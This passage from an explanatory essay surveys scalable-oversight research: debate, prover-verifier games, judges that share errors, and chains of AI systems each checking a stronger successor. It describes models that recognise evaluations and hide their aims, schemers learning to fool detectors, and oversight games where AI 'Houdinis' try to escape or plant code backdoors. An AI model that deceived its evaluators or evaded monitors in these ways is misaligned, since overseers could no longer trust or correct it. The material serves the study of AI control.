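The size of the gap in problem-solving doesn't explain these results. In the first two rows, the debater is about nine points ahead of the judge, but debate helped only the first pair. It also worked with gaps of 32 and 50 points. (The first pair's gain was smaller, at 7.3 points, with a simpler prompt for the judge.)

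Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, where debate didn't help. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, its written reasoning showed that it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and because the two conditions always occurred together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

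Among the successful pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Most of this benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the coding tasks, replacing the critic with a second adviser who proposed and defended its own solution didn't provide the same benefit, so an independent check was more useful than further argument for an answer. The experiment measured only the quality of judgments, and nobody trained a model on them.

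*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also reports that in debate, as models became more capable, the overseer's score rose while the score of the side trying to mislead the judge stayed constant. This is encouraging, but it rests on the assumption that both sides argue in earnest, so it doesn't cover two copies of a model that cooperate with each other.

### Making answers easier to check

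Developers can train the learner to write answers that a weaker judge can check, instead of strengthening the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

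The researchers then turned the task into a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover had to write solutions that the verifier would accept, sometimes correct ones and sometimes wrong ones. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the prover's latest attempts to mislead.

Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to mislead, and people checked the honest solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the honest solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

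They also varied the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used to train it before the game. The game worked similarly for verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training during the game became unstable, perhaps because the verifier couldn't follow the solutions. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds, and people found the solutions hard to check. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they didn't tune the training settings separately for each size.

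Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were more reliable. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every test attack after the first round, while one with a thousandth could still be misled for several more rounds. The results favour a verifier that is far weaker than the prover, but not too weak.

But this game needs correct answers, both to train the verifier and to decide which solutions count as honest. When the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, the researchers found no clear improvement in how well people could check its solutions, though that comparison came from a flawed pilot study. The game shows that solutions written for a small model can also be easier for people to check, but not that the small model could judge a stronger one without an answer key.

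### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge close to the learner in ability may also share its errors, especially if both come from the same model. Suppose a learner and a judge are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%. They will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. One measure of how far their errors overlap is

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

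When a judge and a learner are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, the judge fails on a tenth of the learner's mistakes. They are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If that figure is 90% instead, k, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Both are then wrong on 5% of questions, so the judge fails on half of the learner's mistakes, although its overall accuracy is still 90%.

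*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and including the probability each model gives to every option. In the paper's experiment, nine models judged 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The more similar a model's errors were to the judge's, the higher the judge rated it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

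Part of this correlation arises because capable judges resemble other capable models, which deserve higher ratings. But the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

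A judge from another company may still make the same errors as the model it judges. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they compared only models from different developers. If this continues, independent judges will become harder to find as people rely on them more. However, the study shows only a correlation, because the researchers had no way to make models less similar without changing their abilities. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

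A copy of a model can be a useful critic of its answers, even if the two share some errors. In the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, such a critic helped three of the five judges. A model can make a mistake while solving a problem and notice it when checking the solution. But the critic mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, as one would expect if it shared some blind spots with the model that wrote them.

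### Strengthening a judge without a stronger model

A judge can also improve without becoming a more capable model, if it has more time, more information, better tools or help from copies of itself. In Bowman and colleagues' results, people who had five minutes to read a story answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with about 94% for readers with no time limit. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a model judge that could read the story scored 93%, compared with the 76% it reached after a debate. When a judge mainly lacks information, providing it directly may work better than having models argue about it. Sometimes that isn't possible, because no person has time to read everything a learner has read.

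Tools can settle some disputed facts. Because the program checked quotations, judges didn't have to trust either debater about what the story said. Running code could similarly settle a claim about a bug, leaving the judge to decide whether the bug matters.

Extra copies of a judge, like repeated self-checking, help only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If one copy misses 20% of serious faults, and half of those are faults that every copy misses, adding copies can't reduce the share they all miss below 10%. In the sandwiching experiment, voting raised accuracy on story questions from 77% to 86% when people worked with the model, but only from 49% to 50% when they worked alone, perhaps because none of them had read enough of the story.

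Access to the learner's reasoning could help with informed oversight, since the supervisor might see that a story was copied or that a proof relies on a guess. This works best if the learner's reward doesn't depend on how its reasoning looks. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning directly could encourage the model to hide its intentions. They suggest letting one model reason freely to find an answer and training a second to turn that reasoning into a clear justification.

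All these additions make judging more expensive. If an overseer costs ten times as much to run as the learner, checking one attempt in ten doubles the total cost, while checking one in a hundred adds 10%. A cheaper judge trained on the overseer's decisions must then score the unchecked attempts, and the learner can over-optimize against that judge too.

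## Can a chain of small steps keep ever stronger systems aligned?

A supervisor good enough to judge today's model may not be good enough to judge the model after next. One proposal is to have each trusted model help train and check the next, slightly more capable one. No supervisor then has to oversee a system far beyond its own ability, but the method works only if every step succeeds.

### The case for small steps

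Paul Christiano's ALBA, a 2016 forerunner of iterated amplification, works in rounds:

1. A person trains an agent to take whichever action the person would rate highest on the spot. The agent's decisions are no better than the person's, but it makes them faster.
2. The person and copies of the agent work together as a slower decision-maker that makes better choices than either could alone.
3. This team takes the person's place and trains the next agent.

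Each agent learns only to earn the next rating, so any long-term planning must come from the supervisor. The argument works like a proof by induction. If the starting point is trustworthy and each round preserves that trustworthiness, the last agent is as trustworthy as the first.

More recent versions of the argument don't depend on a particular algorithm. Their supporters want researchers to hand over safety work once an AI system is better at it than people and at least as trustworthy. To test its ability, a developer could remove a year of safety research from its training data and see whether it rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to verify, though supporters point out that human researchers aren't perfectly aligned with society's interests either. The trusted system then builds and checks a slightly more capable successor, which does the same. People only have to align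 the first system, which needn't be much smarter than they are.

Suppose an AI can faithfully simulate a good researcher at work for three months. Many copies of it, working together, might create and check a simulation that stays faithful for six months, and copies of that simulation could then do the same for a year. Eight such doublings would extend the simulation from three months to 64 years.

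Supporters argue that a chain of small steps does more than divide one large leap into pieces, because the capacity to check grows along the chain. More capable models produce work that is harder to evaluate, but they also provide more labour for evaluating it, so each step need not be harder than the last. This is only true if models get better at checking at least as fast as they get better at evading checks.

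### How the risks add up

Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of failure, and one failure ruins everything after it. A chain of 20 steps then has about an 82% chance of success (0.99²⁰), and a chain of 100 steps about 37%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* proposes measuring this decay as a half-life, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. At 1% per step, the half-life is 69 steps. A company that handed over to a new generation every month would reach it in just under six years, and one that did so weekly in about 16 months.

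Smaller steps mean a longer chain, so they help only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps grows. The table shows the chance that a whole chain succeeds under four invented rules for how risk depends on step size. In each, the part of the risk that depends on step size is 20% when a single step covers the whole distance.

| Risk of each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
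| Proportional to the square root of its size | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Proportional to its size | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Proportional to the square of its size | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Proportional to the square of its size, plus a fixed 0.5% | 79.5% | 93% | 60% |

The last rule seems the most realistic, because some risks, such as a bug in the safety tests, don't depend on how much more capable the new model is. Under that rule, the best number of steps is about six. Nobody has measured which rule applies to AI training.

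These figures treat every failure as permanent, but supporters expect trustworthy models to look for mistakes and repair them. If later checks repair four out of five failures before they spread, the risk per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 82% of the time.

Correction can also limit gradual drift. If every step shifts a model's aims by one unit in the same direction, they will have moved 100 units after 100 steps without correction. But if each generation removes half of the accumulated drift, the amount left after each correction never exceeds one unit. This requires a fixed point of comparison, such as a written standard or a preserved early model, because a model that compared its successor only with itself would detect only the latest unit of drift.

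Correlated failures can help or hurt. If all 100 steps succeed or fail together, a 1% risk of failure gives the chain a 99% chance of success, compared with 37% if each step had an independent 1% risk. But correlation also makes correction much less effective, since checkers with the same blind spots miss the same faults.

### Small in ability, large in behaviour

Developers measure the size of a step with tests of ability, but a small rise in ability could bring a large change in behaviour. Critics of the chain argue that new abilities create new kinds of problems. Teaching a model not to invent facts does little to stop it flattering users. Checking that chatbots don't offend people is also poor preparation for checking that a drug-designing model doesn't produce harmful medicines. The critics compare this to computer security, where new features keep creating holes for engineers to patch.

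Supporters reply that the tasks can change gradually too. They argue that a model that behaves well on one-year research projects will meet mostly familiar situations in a slightly longer one. This is more convincing if every model in the chain does research than if the chain leads from an office assistant to a doctor to a legislator. Even research models may cross a threshold where they become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that anyone could train an AI to simulate him without making it dangerous, because he thinks a mind that capable would already have begun to reflect on itself. Supporters accept that such an AI might be dangerous by default, but they think people can study the danger and learn to prevent it.

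*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* includes a toy experiment in which equal gains in general ability produced unequal gains at a specific task. Language models wrote programs to play a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Below a certain level of general ability, more capable models played no better than weaker ones. Above it, performance rose steadily until the models found the winning strategy, after which it stopped improving. If a harmful skill followed the same curve, several generations of models could pass without any sign of it before it started to grow.

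### Flaws that stay hidden

A misaligned model might behave well in tests because it recognizes them. Christiano said in a Hinton Lecture in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that did this to hide its aims could train its successor to share them, and then report that the successor was safe. Comparing the two models wouldn't reveal the problem, however small the gap between them, because both would be hiding the same aims.

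Yudkowsky compares the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, with the people at the bottom expecting honest reports from the top. Supporters agree that the bottom of such a chain couldn't control the top. They rely instead on each generation trusting the next to choose a trustworthy successor.

They also agree that hidden misalignment is the main problem people must solve themselves. If a new model differs only slightly from the last and behaved well under supervision, it is unlikely to behave very differently once it takes over, unless it was pretending. Small steps therefore reduce the danger from unfamiliar situations but not from pretence, which could be present from the first model.

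If a detector finds signs that a model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers, training the model until the signs disappear might only teach it to hide them. A safer option is to discard the model and train another by a different method, using the detector only to accept or reject the result. If half of all new models scheme, and the detector flags 90% of the schemers and 5% of the rest, then 9.5% of the models that pass are schemers. If the developer instead trained every flagged model until it passed, and this only taught the schemers to hide, half of the models that pass would be schemers.

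Rejecting models helps a lot in this example, but not enough for a long chain. With an independent 9.5% risk at every step, a chain of ten steps would succeed only 37% of the time. Developers who keep changing their methods until the detector stops raising alarms may also select methods that produce better liars, though more slowly than if they trained on the detector directly. Critics think this is the central difficulty, because a detector that raises no alarms could mean that the model is honest or that it has learned to fool the detector.

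Supporters suggest several backup measures, including testing one detector against another and rewarding models for reporting other models' misbehaviour. These rewards work best when the models have different goals, so that one gains little from another's success.

### Can alignment survive a change in capability?

Stuart Armstrong, who then worked on AI safety at the University of Oxford, objected that a chain could fail even if no step went wrong. Suppose a reward function matches human happiness in every situation people think to test. A person trains the first agent on it, that agent checks that the second uses the same function, and so on. Eventually an agent with the same aims becomes powerful enough to take over and push the world into situations nobody tested, where maximizing the function is disastrous for people. Armstrong concluded that it makes little sense to call an agent aligned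 without saying how much power it has.

Christiano replied that "aligned" should mean that an agent is trying its best to do what people want. By this standard, an agent would already have failed if it knowingly gave its successor a reward function that would take away people's control. Armstrong asked whether the hardest part of the problem wasn't finding out what people want, when people are so easy to manipulate. Christiano said that an agent can try to help someone without knowing exactly what that person wants, just as one could try to help an alien, and that this would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

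Christiano also acknowledged that a learner might try to help on familiar examples and still behave catastrophically in unfamiliar situations. Armstrong said this probably summed up his whole objection. They disagreed mainly about how to classify the problem. Christiano saw it as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which researchers could solve separately from choosing the right reward. The classification makes little difference to the chain. Even if every generation passes the same ordinary tests, that is weak evidence of how the last one will behave with far more power.

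### Can one version meet every requirement?

In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Christiano's approach, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that he couldn't find a version of the scheme in which everything worked at once, because Christiano's answer to one problem usually seemed to make another worse.

Much of the trouble concerned how closely the basic agent should imitate a person. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as safe as that person. Yudkowsky found this idea exciting, but he thought an AI capable of perfect imitation would have to be superintelligent, so developers would need a dangerous system before they could start. A rougher imitation would require less ability but could differ from the person in harmful ways. Tests might miss the difference, because it is much easier to verify that a program solves a Rubik's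 cube than that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer with access to the agent's internal workings to look for harmful side effects, and he wanted other techniques to identify situations in which the agent might fail badly. Imperfect agents would then make plenty of mistakes without being dangerous. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed".

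Yudkowsky also doubted that many limited agents could produce advanced ideas safely. People can't supply enough examples of month-long work, so each agent would imitate about a day of work. He asked how agents that start with arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day could together invent a calculus-based method for training neural networks. They might manage it by following rules that none of them understood, but then their good intentions couldn't guide the result, because no agent would know what the whole system was doing.

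Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful computation together. He planned to combine them only in ways that added ability without creating a new process with its own goals. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts, and he wanted to settle it with experiments. The amplification experiments he published later that year don't settle it, because the researchers already knew how to divide up every task they used.

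The computation required was another problem. Yudkowsky understood an earlier version to involve training a million predictors and comparing them to catch dishonest ones. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would rule the scheme out, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost rule it out, but he had become more optimistic about other techniques.

Christiano's replies show that the requirements are compatible, but only if researchers can solve several further problems. Yudkowsky concluded that the approach would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but thought most of them would also affect the alternatives.

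### Nested oversight in four games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to estimate how often a chain would succeed. The researchers had language models play games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini, from escaping oversight. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. A 400-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 91% of the time. They also gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game, based on how often it won.

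The table shows the estimated chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the overseer but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one hidden enemy among them | Helps both, but the villagers more | 13.5% |
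| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden fault | Helps both, but the attacker more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Helps the overseer but not the escaping AI | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The figure for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. In the researchers' games, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the low estimate depends on the trends continuing. More capable attackers were also more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but no better at disguising one that did.

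To find the best number of steps, the researchers divided the total gap into equal parts and multiplied the overseer's chances of winning at each one. If each point of general ability adds one point to both players' ratings in the game, their formula simplifies to

chance of success = (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))^(−n)

Here D is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of steps, and a is the overseer's advantage in the game when both players have equal general ability. The table applies this to a 1,000-point gap.

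| Number of steps | No advantage | 200-point advantage | 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 62.1% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 43.8% |

Dividing the capability gap between overseer and system into five or six steps raises the chance of success from 9% to 62% when the game strongly favours the overseer. When the game favours neither side, a single step works best but still almost always fails. Small steps therefore can't make up for an oversight method that gives the overseer no advantage over an equally capable opponent.

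Very small steps also do badly in this model, because they require more steps and each one adds risk. Even an overseer with a 600-point advantage loses about 3% of games against an opponent of equal general ability. As the overseer's advantage grows, the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The assumption that each step adds risk could be realistic if developers train each successor from scratch, since each might be misaligned in a new way. But if they only train an existing system a little further, the new version will probably share most of its predecessor's aims, and the model would overstate the risk of small steps.

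The best number of steps also depended on the game. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, it rose as the total gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for medium gaps but one step was best for wide gaps, because attackers gain more from general ability than overseers do.

The games leave out much of what happens in training. An overseer that wins at Mafia has identified an enemy, but it hasn't made that enemy trustworthy enough to oversee the next game. The calculation assumes that it has, because it replaces each defeated Houdini with a trusted Guard of the same general ability. The researchers also tested only single steps and treated the results of successive steps as independent.

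The Houdinis misbehaved because they were told to, which may be quite different from having learned to misbehave. In Wargames, another model decided what happened, and it tended to repeat itself. For example, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate, appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The researchers point out that describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of the real danger. The more useful finding is that the best step size depends on whether greater ability helps the overseer or its opponent more.

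### Can developers choose the size of the step?

Developers can make the difference between two models almost as small as they like, for instance by saving many versions during one training run, but checking every version takes time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to tell how large a step is.

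METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in skilled human working time. If time horizons doubled every four months (an invented figure), a developer who wanted to keep pace while limiting growth to 10% per step would have to finish checking a new model about every 17 days. If each check took two months, the horizon would grow by about 40% between steps.

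A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or a little over three years at this pace. If every step had a 1% risk of failure, all ten doublings would succeed 90% of the time, but if each step were only a 10% increase, it would take 73 steps, and all of them would succeed only 48% of the time. The smaller steps are safer only if each carries less than about a seventh of the risk of a doubling. Time horizons are a crude measure of step size, because a model could become much better at deception without completing longer tasks.

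AI may be shortening the time available for checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR investigation of Anthropic. The investigation found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version to avoid helping other developers.

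Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought, but still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will limit further acceleration in AI progress.

Supporters of the chain expect AI to speed up safety research as well. If AI systems do research ten times as fast as people, they can do five years' work in six months. But this speeds up checking relative to AI progress only if developers assign enough of that labour to safety and the safety work doesn't depend on slow experiments or human judgment.

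A developer could also slow down, but Christiano worries that poor security would make this difficult. If a company paused to check a powerful model, a rival could steal the model or the methods behind it and continue without the checks. He therefore wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly a year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He admits that few people share this view, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

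Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gives these opinions as a private citizen. He opened his Hinton Lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people would be powerless to stop them. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers proceed at full speed without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover within three years near 50% if companies fail to take proactive steps.

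These are one researcher's judgments about the whole situation, including competition and theft, not estimates of how often a chain of successors would fail. He still hopes for something like such a chain, in which AI systems work out how to align their successors while progress speeds up.
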